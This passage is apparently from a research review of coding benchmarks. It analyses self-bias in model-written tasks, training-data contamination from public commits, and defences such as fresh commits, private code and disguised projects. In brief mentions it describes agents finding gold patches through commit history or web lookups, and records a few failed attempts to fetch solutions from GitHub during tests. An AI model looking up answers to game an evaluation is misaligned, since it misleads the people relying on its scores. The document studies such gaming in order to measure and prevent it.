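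The two models also had different amounts of influence over the tasks. GPT-4o only suggested changes for RefactorBench, while Opus 4.6 planted every flaw in SmellBench, so there is no reason to expect the same self-bias in both benchmarks.

### Crossing authors with solvers

A better experiment would have several models write tasks from the same code, and have every model attempt every set. An independent grader, such as the project's existing tests, should score the attempts. Unlike the author-winner comparison, this design separates how good each solver is, how hard each author's tasks are, and whether a solver does unusually well on its own tasks.

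The results in *SWE-at-Scale* come close to this, although its designers collected them to compare difficulty and did not analyse them for self-bias. Three models created bugs by two of the methods from SWE-smith, using files from SWE-bench Verified. Four models then tried to solve the tasks, and the projects' tests graded them. The table gives the percentage solved:

| Method and author | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | GLM-5.3-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash |
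|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs: DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.9 | 35.8 | 57.8 | 64.0 |
| Planted bugs: GPT-5.4-mini | 75.2 | 56.0 | 59.1 | 66.8 |
| Planted bugs: Qwen3.5-9B | 77.8 | 40.2 | 51.6 | 64.9 |
| Rewritten functions: DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67.8 | 25.1 | 47.4 | 56.3 |
| Rewritten functions: GPT-5.4-mini | 60.7 | 31.9 | 45.2 | 55.9 |
| Rewritten functions: Qwen3.5-9B | 70.9 | 38.5 | 48.4 | 72.8 |

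GPT-5.4-mini solved 56.0% of the bugs it had planted and an average of 38.0% of those from the two other models that planted bugs, a self-bias of 18 percentage points. Some of this may be because GPT-5.4-mini planted easier bugs. GLM-5.3-Flash wrote none of the tasks, so its scores offer a rough check on difficulty. It scored 4.4 points higher on GPT-5.4-mini's bugs than on the others, and subtracting that leaves about 14 points of self-bias.

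The same calculation gives much smaller values in the other three cases:

| Author and solver | Method | Self-bias | After allowing for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Planted bugs | 18.0 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Rewritten functions | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Planted bugs | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Rewritten functions | 2.0 | 1.4 |

All four adjusted values are positive, but three are small enough to be due to chance, since each set contains at most 500 tasks. The large value for GPT-5.4-mini is the best evidence so far that a model can have a substantial advantage on bugs it inserted, even when tests determine the scores.

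This evidence is not conclusive. The designers kept a bug only if it broke a test within five attempts, so the sets of bugs written by the three models do not cover exactly the same files. The designers also never gave a model a task description it had written itself. This removes any advantage from familiar wording, but it means that solvers may have read different descriptions of the same bug. The adjustment also depends on a single model, GLM-5.3-Flash, which scored only slightly better on Qwen3.5-9B's rewritten functions than on the others. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-mini both scored better on Qwen3.5-9B's functions than on the ones they had rewritten themselves.

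A model may do better on tasks written by a related model. Qwen3.8-Flash solved 72.8% of the functions that Qwen3.5-9B rewrote, compared with about 56% of those rewritten by the other two models. It had no similar advantage on the bugs that Qwen3.5-9B planted, so the higher score may be due more to that particular set of functions than to the relationship between the models.

A conclusive experiment would use only files for which every task-writing model had produced a valid task, and one person would write all the descriptions. It would also include bugs written by human programmers, and several solver models that had written none of the tasks. For refactoring, where tests are not enough, experienced developers could compare the solutions without knowing which models had written them or the task.

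## Evidence that models have seen the public commits

Tasks built from human commits avoid self-bias, but their solutions are usually public, and models may have been trained on them. Outsiders can rarely check this directly because most companies keep their training data secret. Researchers instead test what models can reproduce from memory, how closely their solutions match the developers' code, and whether their scores fall when familiar code is changed to look unfamiliar.

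### How a commit reaches a model

The fix to Django's username check (task django-11099 in SWE-bench) has left traces in many places:

- The project's history contains the old line, the new line and a message about the change.
- Later releases of Django contain the corrected pattern, so a model can learn the answer from an ordinary copy of the code without seeing the commit.
- Release notes describe changes in words and often name new functions and settings.
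- Discussions of an issue may include a solution, as Grosse's ticket did. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study by Aleithan and colleagues, who found the solution in the issue's text or comments for 32.67% of successful patches.
- Copies of the benchmark put the task's number, description, gold patch and tests side by side.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models among the training data. These sources could include every item above. The generated text could also contain answers that another model had memorised.

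A model's training cut-off may rule out some sources of contamination but not others. SWE-bench appeared in 2023, so training data that ended in 2022 cannot include the benchmark, but it may include the commits used to build it.

### Reciting a patch, knowing a project and scoring higher

A model recites a patch if it reproduces the developers' lines without seeing the code. Knowledge of a project is broader and includes, for example, the fact that Django checks usernames in a file called `validators.py`. Experienced Django programmers use such knowledge in their work too, but it doesn't help with a company's private code, so a score that depends on it overstates how well the model would do there.

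Neither kind of memory necessarily raises a score, since the model might have solved the task anyway. Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *E2E-SWE*, measured both copying and success. They asked 13 models to write 186 complete programs from descriptions, without internet access. Each description was based on a public GitHub project, and the measure of copying was:

containment = 12-token sequences shared with the original ÷ all 12-token sequences in the model's code

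Claude Opus 4.8 reached 98.5% on one task. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each exceeded 50% on 24 to 30 tasks, while eight other models never exceeded 50% on any task. GPT-5.6 Sol had the third-highest score without ever exceeding 15%. Ordinary programming conventions therefore can't explain the Claude models' figures, and these models must have memorised large parts of some projects.

The effect on their scores is unclear. On the tasks with more than 50% containment, Fable 5's success rate was 0.6 percentage points lower than on its other tasks, while Opus 5's was 9.6 points higher and Opus 4.8's was 5.3 points higher. With so few tasks, each difference has a margin of error of about 20 points, so copying may have helped a lot or not at all. The memorised projects may also have been easier or harder than the rest. Because a program had to pass every test, one wrongly remembered line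 could make an otherwise accurate copy fail.

### OpenAI's probe of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its researchers considered almost impossible. In one of them, django-14725, the hidden tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the description does not explicitly ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote that this parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" (versions of Django) and implemented it.

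OpenAI attributes this knowledge to Django's release notes, although later versions of the code contain the same name. Either way, GPT-5.2 remembered a name that a programmer working from the description would have had to guess. Memory is especially useful when a task's description leaves out a required detail like this.

OpenAI looked for contamination more widely by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's number, description, gold patch and tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out details and could change its questions and instructions or write the opening words of the other model's answer.

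After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the task the answer contained and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong". For strong cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the examples they published.

The clearest example is Gemini's answer about django-11099. GPT-5 gave Gemini the task number and asked for the description and the patch. Gemini named the right file and line numbers and replaced `$` with `\Z` in both validators, exactly as the developer had. The task number is also the pull request number, so Gemini had probably seen it next to the fix, either on the pull request's page or in a copy of the benchmark.

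Gemini reproduced the ticket less accurately. Its version proposes the pattern that Django eventually adopted, whereas Grosse had proposed one that began with `\A`.

The other two published examples are weaker evidence that a model knew the answer. OpenAI says GPT-5.2 produced the exact gold patch for a task about logging in to Django. The two new lines are correct, but GPT-5.2 put them three lines too early, before the program checks whether the user has supplied something other than a username, such as an email address, so the patch would lock those users out.

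Claude Opus 4.5 quoted four lines and a comment from Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word. The gold patch deletes these lines, so any model attempting the task can read them in the starting code, and having memorised them helps little.

The probe shows that all three models had seen some of the tasks or the code behind them. But OpenAI does not report how many tasks produced strong evidence, so the probe gives no contamination rate. OpenAI also does not compare a model's scores on the tasks it could recite with its scores on the rest. The `edit_only` case suggests that memory can turn a failure into a success, but it does not show how often this happens.

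OpenAI also ran the probe on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with larger tasks. It found fewer and milder cases, and no model recited a complete gold patch. This may be partly because longer patches are harder to recite. Figures from Raghavendra and colleagues imply that the changes in SWE-bench Pro are up to 15 times as large as those in SWE-bench Verified.

### The Schrödinger study

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) estimates the two missing figures, how many tasks models remember and how much this affects scores.

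For the first estimate, human experts questioned the model about each task in SWE-bench Verified. They split the task description into pieces, ordered from general to specific. The model started with the task's number and a few pieces, but no code, patch or tests. After each round, the experts checked its answer for correct details they had not yet revealed, then decided whether to reveal more or ask for something more concrete.

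In the username task, the opening piece might say only that Django accepts some invalid usernames. A model that named `validators.py` would show recall of the file, one that said the end of the pattern was at fault would show recall of the repair logic, and one that wrote the line with `\Z` would show recall of the patch. Every model showed clear evidence of leakage on more than 325 of the 500 tasks (65%), and recalled details of the patch or tests on more than 90 (18%).

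These figures probably include some correct guesses. A capable programmer could guess that Django checks usernames in a file with "validators" in its name, and `\Z` is a standard way to match the end of a string in Python. A comparison with tasks that the models could not have seen would show how often guessing succeeds, but Chen and colleagues don't describe one.

*Cross-Context Verification* reports that, in an earlier study by Liang and colleagues, models gave the correct file path up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench and up to 53% for projects outside it. The gap suggests some memory of the SWE-bench projects, but the 53% suggests that models can often find the right file without having seen the task. Models are less likely to guess a long patch or an arbitrary name, so the 18% figure is better evidence of memorisation than the 65%.

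### What happens when the code looks unfamiliar

To estimate the effect on scores, Chen and colleagues disguised the projects while keeping the behaviour of the code the same. They made four changes:

1. A language model rewrote the task description.
2. A program gave the project's files, classes and functions new names. For example, `QuerySet` could become `LedgerSuite`.
3. A program changed the order of functions and classes within the files affected by the gold patch.
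4. An AI agent rewrote the code near the bug without fixing it.

The researchers made three disguised versions of each task and averaged the results. Tests confirmed that the reordered and rewritten code worked as before and still contained the bug.

| Model | Original | Renaming only | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
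| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not tested | 42.3% |

The full disguise lowered scores by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Rewriting the description alone did not change the two GPT models' scores and lowered DeepSeek's by 2 points, so recognising the original wording seems to matter little. Renaming had the largest effect of any single change.

The agents also took longer to navigate the project. More than 80% of the extra actions by GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek were spent exploring it, rather than editing or testing it. In one Django task, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 but produced the same patch.

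The lower scores have at least three possible explanations. The new names may prevent a model from recognising a memorised commit, remove the benefit of its familiarity with Django, or be misleading in themselves. For example, calling a set of database queries `LedgerSuite` could mislead even someone who had never heard of Django.

To test whether the disguise makes tasks harder in general, Chen and colleagues applied it to 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini was released. The model solved 19 tasks (17.27%) with the disguise and the same number without it. With the disguise, it took 8% more actions, compared with 76% more on SWE-bench Verified.

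This is some evidence that confusing names are not the main reason, but the sample is small. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini solved about a quarter fewer tasks with the disguise. The same proportional drop from 19 would be only four or five tasks, and random variation could hide a drop that small.

The newer tasks also can't show whether a model remembers a commit or knows the project, because many of them may come from projects the model knew less well. A better comparison would use recent commits from the projects in SWE-bench Verified. If the disguise lowered scores on new Django commits as much as on old ones, the cause would be knowledge of Django or confusing names. If it lowered scores only on old commits, memory of those commits would be the better explanation.

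Gemini had the largest drop, 14.4 points, and the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage. This is consistent with memorization having raised its score, but they did not report its drop on the other 200 tasks for comparison.

The 6.0 to 14.4 points therefore don't measure how much contamination raises scores. They may include other effects and may miss some of the models' memory of the commits. New names would not, for example, stop a model from remembering that the username pattern should end in `\Z`.

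### How closely agents' solutions match the merged patches

Raghavendra and colleagues looked for memorisation in the refactoring tasks of SWE Atlas, which come from merged pull requests. They compared each successful solution by two agents with the gold patch, using Jaccard similarity:

similarity = distinct added lines in both patches ÷ distinct added lines in either patch

On average, Claude Opus 4.6 shared 51% of its added lines with the gold patch, and GPT-5.4 shared 35%. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude from this limited overlap that the agents wrote their solutions independently.

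The similarity score understates how much the patches overlap. Two 100-line patches with 50 lines in common have a similarity of 50 ÷ 150, or 0.33. For patches of equal length, a score of 0.51 means they share about two-thirds of their lines, and 0.35 means about half.

Still, much of this overlap could arise without any memory of the patch. When developers move a function to another file, its lines count as additions there, and an agent that moves the same function adds the same lines. Many descriptions also specify names that the new code must use. Agents had less existing code to move when they wrote tests, and there the average similarity to the reference solution was only about 0.1.

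Averages can also hide a few memorised patches. An average similarity of 0.51 could mean that one solution in five was identical to the gold patch and the others had a similarity of about 0.39. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, even the models that copied most did so heavily on only a minority of tasks. Raghavendra and colleagues say the distribution of similarities does not fit verbatim memorisation, but the full distribution would be more informative than the averages they publish.

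The agents had internet access, so they could also have looked up the answers. A search of their actions showed that they looked for content on GitHub's file server in 4 of 210 trials, all of which failed.

Even very low similarity would not rule out a memorized design. In the open version of CodeTaste's Mockito task, a model could remember how the developers split one package into five, which is the main decision, and make the same split in code that matches few of their lines. In the `edit_only` case, remembering one name may have been enough.

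CodeTaste provides some indirect evidence that models do not often remember designs in this way. Given only a hint, GPT-5.2 scored poorly because it seldom chose the developers' refactoring. If it had remembered and used many of those refactorings, it should have scored higher. But a short hint may not be enough for a model to recall a commit, so models could remember more than these scores suggest.

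### Untested refactoring benchmarks

The SWE Atlas comparison is a rare test of refactorings taken from real projects. OpenAI's probe and the Schrödinger study did not cover refactoring benchmarks.

Xu and colleagues list SWE-Refactor's language, refactoring types and size as limitations. They do not list contamination, even though the tasks come from well-known projects such as Guava, which has more than 51,000 GitHub stars. In one experiment, they gave GPT-4o-mini examples of other refactorings and made sure none came from SWE-Refactor, but they report no similar check on what the models had seen in training.

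They did measure how closely the models' code resembles the developers', using the CodeBLEU score, and they interpret a close resemblance as a sign of human-like code. Memorisation could also produce a close resemblance, but CodeBLEU would be a poor test for memorisation because Qwen2.5 Coder 7B and DeepSeek-V3 scored almost the same (0.582 and 0.584), although Qwen solved 6 tasks and DeepSeek solved 457.

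The names of extracted methods would make a better test. Alluxio's developers called a new method `getCandidateDirInTier()`, but they could have chosen many other names. If a model often produced the developers' exact names, but did so less often for commits made after its training cut-off, it would probably have memorized the earlier ones.

Disguising the projects should also work well for SWE-Refactor, because RefactoringMiner does not require an extracted method to have a particular name. Researchers would only have to rename everything consistently before giving the code to the model.

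Contamination may raise scores less on SWE-Refactor than on SWE-bench Verified, because the task specifies the type of refactoring and a model does not have to reproduce the developers' version. DeepSeek-V3 solved only 19% of the Move Method tasks, so any memory it had of where the developers moved those methods did not help much. Its 68% on Extract Method is harder to interpret because nobody has tested how much of it comes from code the model had already seen.

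## Ways of reducing contamination and what each gives up

A model can produce the fix for Django's username check without working it out. It may remember `\Z` from training, or it may find the line during the test, for instance in a later version of Django. Some defences target memorisation and others target lookup, and each makes the benchmark worse in some other way.

### Using only recent commits

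A model cannot have trained on commits made after its training cut-off. SWE-rebench, a benchmark run by the technology company Nebius, therefore collects new tasks continuously.

To build the first version of *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) downloaded about 450,000 pull requests from more than 30,000 Python projects. Filters much like those of SWE-bench left about 153,400 candidates. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, then read each project's installation files and wrote up to three sets of installation instructions, revising any that produced errors. This worked for at least one task in 31% of the projects. A program then ran the tests with and without the developers' patch, which left 21,336 tasks. The benchmark used 294 of them, and the rest serve mainly as training material.

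The leaderboard marks a result as possibly contaminated if it includes issues older than the model's release. The release date is a cautious choice, since companies stop collecting training data some time before they release a model.

Tasks therefore go out of date as new models appear. Andriushchenko (2026), in *swe-rebench/swe-rebench-leaderboard*, lists 860 tasks as of June 2026, but only the most recent are newer than the latest models. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* describes a 110-task update covering March, April and part of May 2026. If a model solves half of 110 tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points, too wide to rank models with similar scores. The update replaced small monthly additions with a larger batch, which narrows the margin but makes researchers wait longer for new tasks.

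Pure refactorings are scarcer still. At SWE-Refactor's yield of one task per 136 commits, 110 fresh tasks would require about 15,000 new commits.

Continuous collection also leaves less time for checking. Instead of having engineers review every task, as for SWE-bench Verified, Badertdinov and colleagues trained a language model to imitate those reviews, and tested it on 413 examples that it had not seen. The last column shows how often a program would be right if it always gave the more common answer:

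| Judgement | Model's accuracy | Always the common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task take over an hour? | 81% | 76% |
| Is the issue clear? | 79% | 80% |
| Do the tests check the fix fairly? | 67% | 56% |

By this measure, the model is no better at judging clarity than a program that gives the same verdict every time. According to the SWE-rebench website, some tasks may be unsolvable or badly described, which may make scores look lower. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) extends the method to 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages, again without manual verification.

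Such flaws make it hard to tell how much contamination the fresh tasks remove. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 solved 39.7% of SWE-bench Verified but only 21.3% of the SWE-rebench tasks from March and April 2025. Badertdinov and colleagues suggest that contamination may have inflated some of the SWE-bench Verified scores, but unclear descriptions and unfair tests would also lower the SWE-rebench scores. Flawed tasks alone would not easily explain why Qwen2.5-72B's score fell much less, from 11.3% to 9.3%. But the published percentages imply that the newer set had only about 105 tasks, so Qwen's true score on it could be several points higher or lower.

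### Old code in new projects

Recent projects can contain code that a model has already seen. Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, developed a test for this that needs only the model's text output:

1. A program finds snippets that occur several times in a project and contain a word that is rare in other projects and hard to guess from the text before it.
2. The model receives the text before that word and writes many continuations. If any of them contains the exact word, the snippet counts as a hit.
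3. The program compares the number of hits with the number it would expect from a model that had never seen the project.

Suppose the model scores *k* hits on *n* snippets, and that the chance of a hit is P₀ if the project is unfamiliar. The probability of getting at least *k* hits by luck is:

p = Σ C(n, i) × P₀ⁱ × (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* snippets out of *n*. With 20 snippets and P₀ = 0.1, an unfamiliar project should give about two hits. Five or more would occur by chance only 4.3% of the time, so five hits are enough to flag the project at the usual 5% threshold. Four or more would occur by chance about 13% of the time, so four hits are not enough.

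Wu and colleagues got the best results with P₀ set to about 0.08 for Python and 0.2 for Java, whose code is more repetitive and so easier to guess. They also give more weight to hits on rare and unpredictable words. The formula assumes that the snippets are independent, which is only roughly true within one project, so they first remove near-duplicates.

Wu and colleagues applied the test to RepoBench, in which models complete lines of code. Its 580 projects first appeared on GitHub between October and December 2023, after the three tested models' reported training cut-offs, with what they call minimal overlap. The test flagged 78 projects (13%) for CodeLlama-34B, 82 (14%) for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite and 68 (12%) for GPT-4o, slightly below the "approximately 15%" they report. At the 5% threshold, chance could account for up to 29 flags per model, which would leave about 7% to 9% of the projects.

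One flagged project combines several Java teaching programs. A project with the same name and similar content has been on GitHub since 2018, so the model could have learned the code years before this copy appeared.

SWE-rebench takes new fixes from existing projects instead of looking for new projects, so the RepoBench figure is not a contamination rate for it. The code around a fix may be old and familiar, but the fix itself is usually new, unless a developer copied it from elsewhere. On a fresh Django task, a model therefore couldn't recite the patch, but it could still use its knowledge of Django.

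Designers can remove contaminated tasks from an old benchmark instead of collecting new ones. BenchChecker's second stage compares each gold patch with the last version of the project before the model's training cut-off. If that version still contains the corrected code, or code close enough to pass the tests, the task counts as contaminated.

For recent models such as Claude 4, this leaves 174 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The leading submission as of October 2025 solved 78.8% of the full set and 74.7% of the remaining tasks. On tasks that should take a developer one to four hours, its score fell from 45% to 36%. Wu and colleagues conclude that models rely more on memory on harder bugs, but only 25 of the longer tasks remained, so the margin of error is about 19 points.

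The remaining tasks may also be harder for reasons unrelated to memorization. Most of the patches predate 2023, so a task usually passes the filter because developers later removed or rewrote the fix. Code that needs repeated rewriting may be difficult. The second stage never queries the model, so it can show that an answer was available but not that the model learned it.

### Using private or restrictively licensed code

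SWE-Bench Pro, from Scale AI, relies on restricted access instead of dates. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, divide its 1,865 tasks into three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Source | Who can see the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects with copyleft licences | Anyone |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects with copyleft licences | Scale AI |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private projects from start-ups | Scale AI |

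A copyleft licence such as the GPL lets anyone use and change the code, but people who distribute a modified version must do so under the same licence. Deng and colleagues argue that this makes companies unlikely to train on such code.

The tasks come from pairs of consecutive commits. The designers excluded changes of ten lines or fewer to keep the tasks substantial, and the average solution changes 107 lines in four files. Engineers set up each project by hand. Experts then rewrote the descriptions, listed the requirements that the tests enforce and, where necessary, named the functions and classes that the tests use. This took far more human work per task than SWE-rebench did, but OpenAI later found flawed tasks in this benchmark too.

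Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page calls the licence a "legal deterrent". The code is still on GitHub, so a company can collect it if it ignores the licence or believes training on the code is lawful anyway. OpenAI's probe found signs of contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, though milder than in SWE-bench Verified, so the licences did not fully prevent contamination.

The commercial code is better protected because it was never public. The 2025 scores below come from Scale Labs. The private scores for 2026 come from the software vendor Morph, which reproduces them from Scale AI's leaderboard as of 14 September.

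| Model | Public set | Commercial set | Commercial ÷ public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 22.7% | 17.8% | 78% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 23.1% | 14.9% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 59.1% | 43.4% | 73% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (2026) | 61.5% | 51.5% | 84% |

A model's public and commercial scores are comparable only if they come from similar runs. GPT-5 scored 23.1% on the public set in one group of runs and 41.8% in another, and Scale Labs lists runs with different limits on cost and number of steps. Comparing the 41.8% with GPT-5's commercial score of 14.9% would give a far larger gap than the one in the table.

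All four models did worse on private code, which could mean that they had memorized some of the public tasks. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of commercial projects. The results fit both explanations, because the public and private sets contain different projects and nobody has shown that their tasks are equally hard.

The change over time is more informative. According to OpenAI, the best public score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The best commercial score in the table also rose, from 17.8% to 51.5%, when it should have stayed low if memorised answers were behind most of the public progress. Some of the commercial increase may come from better software for running the models, but little of it can come from having seen the tasks. The commercial score did fall further behind in relative terms, from about 76% of the public score to about 64%.

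Scale AI is keeping the held-out set to check for overfitting, which occurs when a model improves on the published tasks but not on similar ones. A lower score on the held-out set than on the public set would suggest that developers had tuned their models to the public set or trained on it. Comparing the scores would not show whether models had learned from the original commits, because those are on GitHub for both sets.

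Privacy makes a benchmark harder to check. Outsiders can examine the public tasks and report tests that reject correct answers, but they have to take the quality of the commercial tasks on trust. To avoid leaking the commercial code, Deng and colleagues used only the public tasks to analyze why models fail. To test a model that runs only on its developer's computers, Scale AI has to send private code to that company, so the protection depends on what the company does with it. The commercial set is also small, with margins of error of up to 6.1 points.

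Designers can combine several of these defences. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), a code review benchmark, uses pull requests from a six-month period, favours GPL projects and gives lower ratings to projects with many GitHub stars, which are more likely to be in training data. Kumar acknowledges that some risk of contamination remains. Favouring less popular projects also makes the benchmark less representative of the software most people use.

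### Blocking lookup during the test

A copy of a project often comes with its full history, including commits made after the task's starting point. An agent that searches the history with `git log` may find the developers' solution. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on an AI model for scientific work, describes modifying SWE-Bench Pro's official test environment to prevent this. CodeTaste deletes the history and also restricts internet access.

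These measures take little effort and prevent a kind of cheating that would make a score meaningless, but they don't stop a model from reproducing code it memorized in training. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, the Claude models that copied large parts of public projects had no internet access.

Deleting the commit history and cutting off internet access make the work less realistic. Developers read old commits to find out why somebody wrote a line a certain way, and a refactoring that ignores those reasons may undo an earlier fix. Benchmark designers can keep this information by deleting only the commits made after the task's starting point. Cutting off internet access to stop agents from looking up solutions also stops them from reading a library's documentation, which gives an advantage to models that remember it.

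Scores from modified environments are not strictly comparable with earlier scores. If one company removes the commit history and another leaves it in, a difference between their results may be due to the environment rather than the models.

### Altering public code

Another approach is to change the task so that the exact problem is new. Chen and colleagues did this by disguising the code around real bugs, but this risked confusing models that had never seen the original code.

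Planting new flaws, as SmellBench does, changes the problem itself. Lin and colleagues write that the benchmark avoids data leakage because it contains only newly generated cases.

The flaws are new, but the reference answers are the original code of popular public projects such as Click. Suppose the receipt program is public and already has a separate `order_total` function. To plant a flaw, an agent moves the calculation back into `print_receipt`. No model has been trained on this exact task, but a model trained on the project's code may have memorized the name and contents of `order_total`.

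SmellBench would do badly on BenchChecker's second stage because the answer to each task is the project's code from just before the agent planted the flaw. Every task would count as contaminated if that version was older than the model's cut-off and the project was in its training data. The answers to tasks with planted flaws can therefore be more exposed than those from old commits, some of which developers have since rewritten. The same applies to the bugs in SWE-smith.

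There is some evidence that models do not often restore the original code from memory. Even the best model scored only about half as high as the original code on smell elimination, and models that reproduced the original files should have scored much higher. Partial memory could still help, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5, running in the Qwen Code agent, found the right class or method in 88.8% of cases, and remembering how the project used to be organised would make that easier.

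Lin and colleagues could test for this by planting the same kinds of flaws in private code, or in files that developers wrote after the models' cut-offs. If models removed fewer flaws there than in equally complicated files from Click, memory would be a likely reason. Using only such files would also greatly strengthen the decontamination claim, but it would bring back the shortage of fresh code, and the flaws would still reflect the tendencies of the model that planted them.

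### Recent commits may not be human

Using recent commits in a commit-mined benchmark lowers the risk of contamination because they are less likely to be in models' training data, but coding agents may have written them. Commits from before coding agents existed are reliably human, but they have been available as training data for years.

In *Agentic Refactoring*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025) studied refactorings by coding agents in open-source Java projects. They started from 932,791 pull requests created by five agents. After excluding tutorials, toy examples and copies of other projects, they had 14,998 commits from 1,613 projects. RefactoringMiner found 15,451 refactorings in 5,789 of these commits.

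Project maintainers merged 86.9% of the pull requests, so this code is now part of the history that benchmark designers search. A rule that accepts only merged changes will not exclude it.

The agents' most common refactorings were changing a variable's type (11.8%), renaming a parameter (10.4%) and renaming a variable (8.5%). SWE-Refactor uses none of these types, so a new version built from recent commits would contain less of the agents' work than one would expect from the raw numbers. It would still contain some, because RefactoringMiner compares code and does not identify who wrote it. Benchmarks that cover larger changes lack this protection. SWE-Bench ProMax uses only commits made after January 2025, and CodeTaste includes pull requests merged in 2025.

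Horikawa and colleagues also report that agents explicitly intended to refactor in 26.1% of the commits. This figure is probably too high, because they counted any commit that contained a refactoring and had a message matching one of 87 patterns. The patterns include words beginning with "add", "fix" and "chang", so a commit that contained a refactoring and had the message "Add login page" would count.

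Because the study began with pull requests already attributed to agents, it cannot show what share of all commits agents write. Estimating that would require a reliable way to detect authorship, which is difficult. An agent that opens its own pull request usually leaves a trace, such as an account name, but one working in a developer's editor may leave none, because the developer commits the code under their own name. OpenAI's Codex accounts for 89.3% of the commits in the study and Claude Code for only 0.6%. This difference may reflect how easy each tool's work is to recognise as much as how widely developers use it.

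Kumar's filter for SWE-PRBench looks for review comments from known AI accounts and for signs of generated text, such as three or more headings in one comment. It excludes a pull request if more than 30% of the comments look AI-written. The filter will miss a short AI-written comment that someone pastes under their own name, and it may flag a human-written comment that has several headings. It also examines only the reviews, so code written by an agent can pass if people reviewed it.

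Even a fairly good detector would leave some agents' work in a benchmark. Suppose agents wrote 30% of recent commits, and a detector catches 80% of these while wrongly rejecting 5% of human ones. Out of 1,000 commits, 60 by agents and 665 by people would remain, so about 8% of the supposedly human tasks would come from agents. If the detector caught only half of the agents' commits, the share would be about 18%.

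Tasks mined from commits that a coding agent wrote can have the weaknesses of both commit-mined and model-written tasks. The solution is public, so later models may train on it. The agent may also have written the tests, which can then depend on names or details it chose. A related model that tends to make the same choices would pass more often.

Private projects do not solve this problem, because start-ups use coding agents too. Designers can pay programmers to write new solutions and keep them unpublished, as was done for RefactorBench, but that benchmark has only 100 tasks. They would also have to make sure the programmers did not use AI.

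## Whether the developers' patch and tests are a fair answer key

A commit may make a poor answer key even if a person wrote every line of it and no model was trained on it. Developers write tests to confirm that their change works and to catch later changes that undo it. A benchmark relies on the same tests to accept every correct solution and reject every wrong one, which is much harder.

Tests that are too strict make models look worse than they are, and tests that are too lenient make them look better. Audits published in 2026 found many tests of both kinds in the most widely used coding benchmarks.

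### How a good commit becomes a poor label

In task django-16667 from SWE-bench, a Django form element for choosing dates crashes on an extremely large year. The only change requested in the issue is to stop the crash, but the hidden test passes only if the element returns exactly "0-0-0". Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that a fix could just as well stop the crash by returning the submitted values unchanged, as the element already does for other invalid dates, but that fix would fail the test.

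The test made sense for Django's developers, who had chosen "0-0-0" and wanted to know if anyone changed it. It is unfair only to a programmer who has to pass it without knowing that they chose that string.

Descriptions cause problems too, because developers don't write issues to stand alone. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* notes that issues and pull requests often involve long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. These may settle details missing from the original issue. SWE-bench leaves out comments made after the first commit, including anything the developers agreed in them. *Agentless*, a study of automated repair, inspected the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), 10% of them lacked information a solver needed, such as a required name or an exact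 string.

Tangled commits add requirements unrelated to the description. *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2020) measured how common tangling is. Dozens of researchers and programmers labelled the changed lines in 3,498 bug-fixing commits from 28 Java projects, with four people labelling each line. A label counted if at least three of them agreed.

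Only 25.1% of the 289,904 changed lines helped to fix a bug. Tests made up 39.6% and documentation 14.0%. These additions are mostly harmless, since adding a test along with a fix is good practice. In the median commit, 75% of the changed lines in production code, the code that users run, helped to fix the bug. Refactoring appeared in 7.8% of the commits and unrelated improvements in 2.9%. Both figures may be low, because the labellers disagreed on 14.3% of the production lines, usually about whether a line belonged to the fix.

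Earlier studies counted tangled commits instead of lines and found rates of at least 15%, 17% and 22%. In the study with the lowest rate, the researchers could not classify 2,498 of their 3,047 commits. Of the 549 they could classify, 298 (54%) were tangled, so the true rate may be much higher than 15%.

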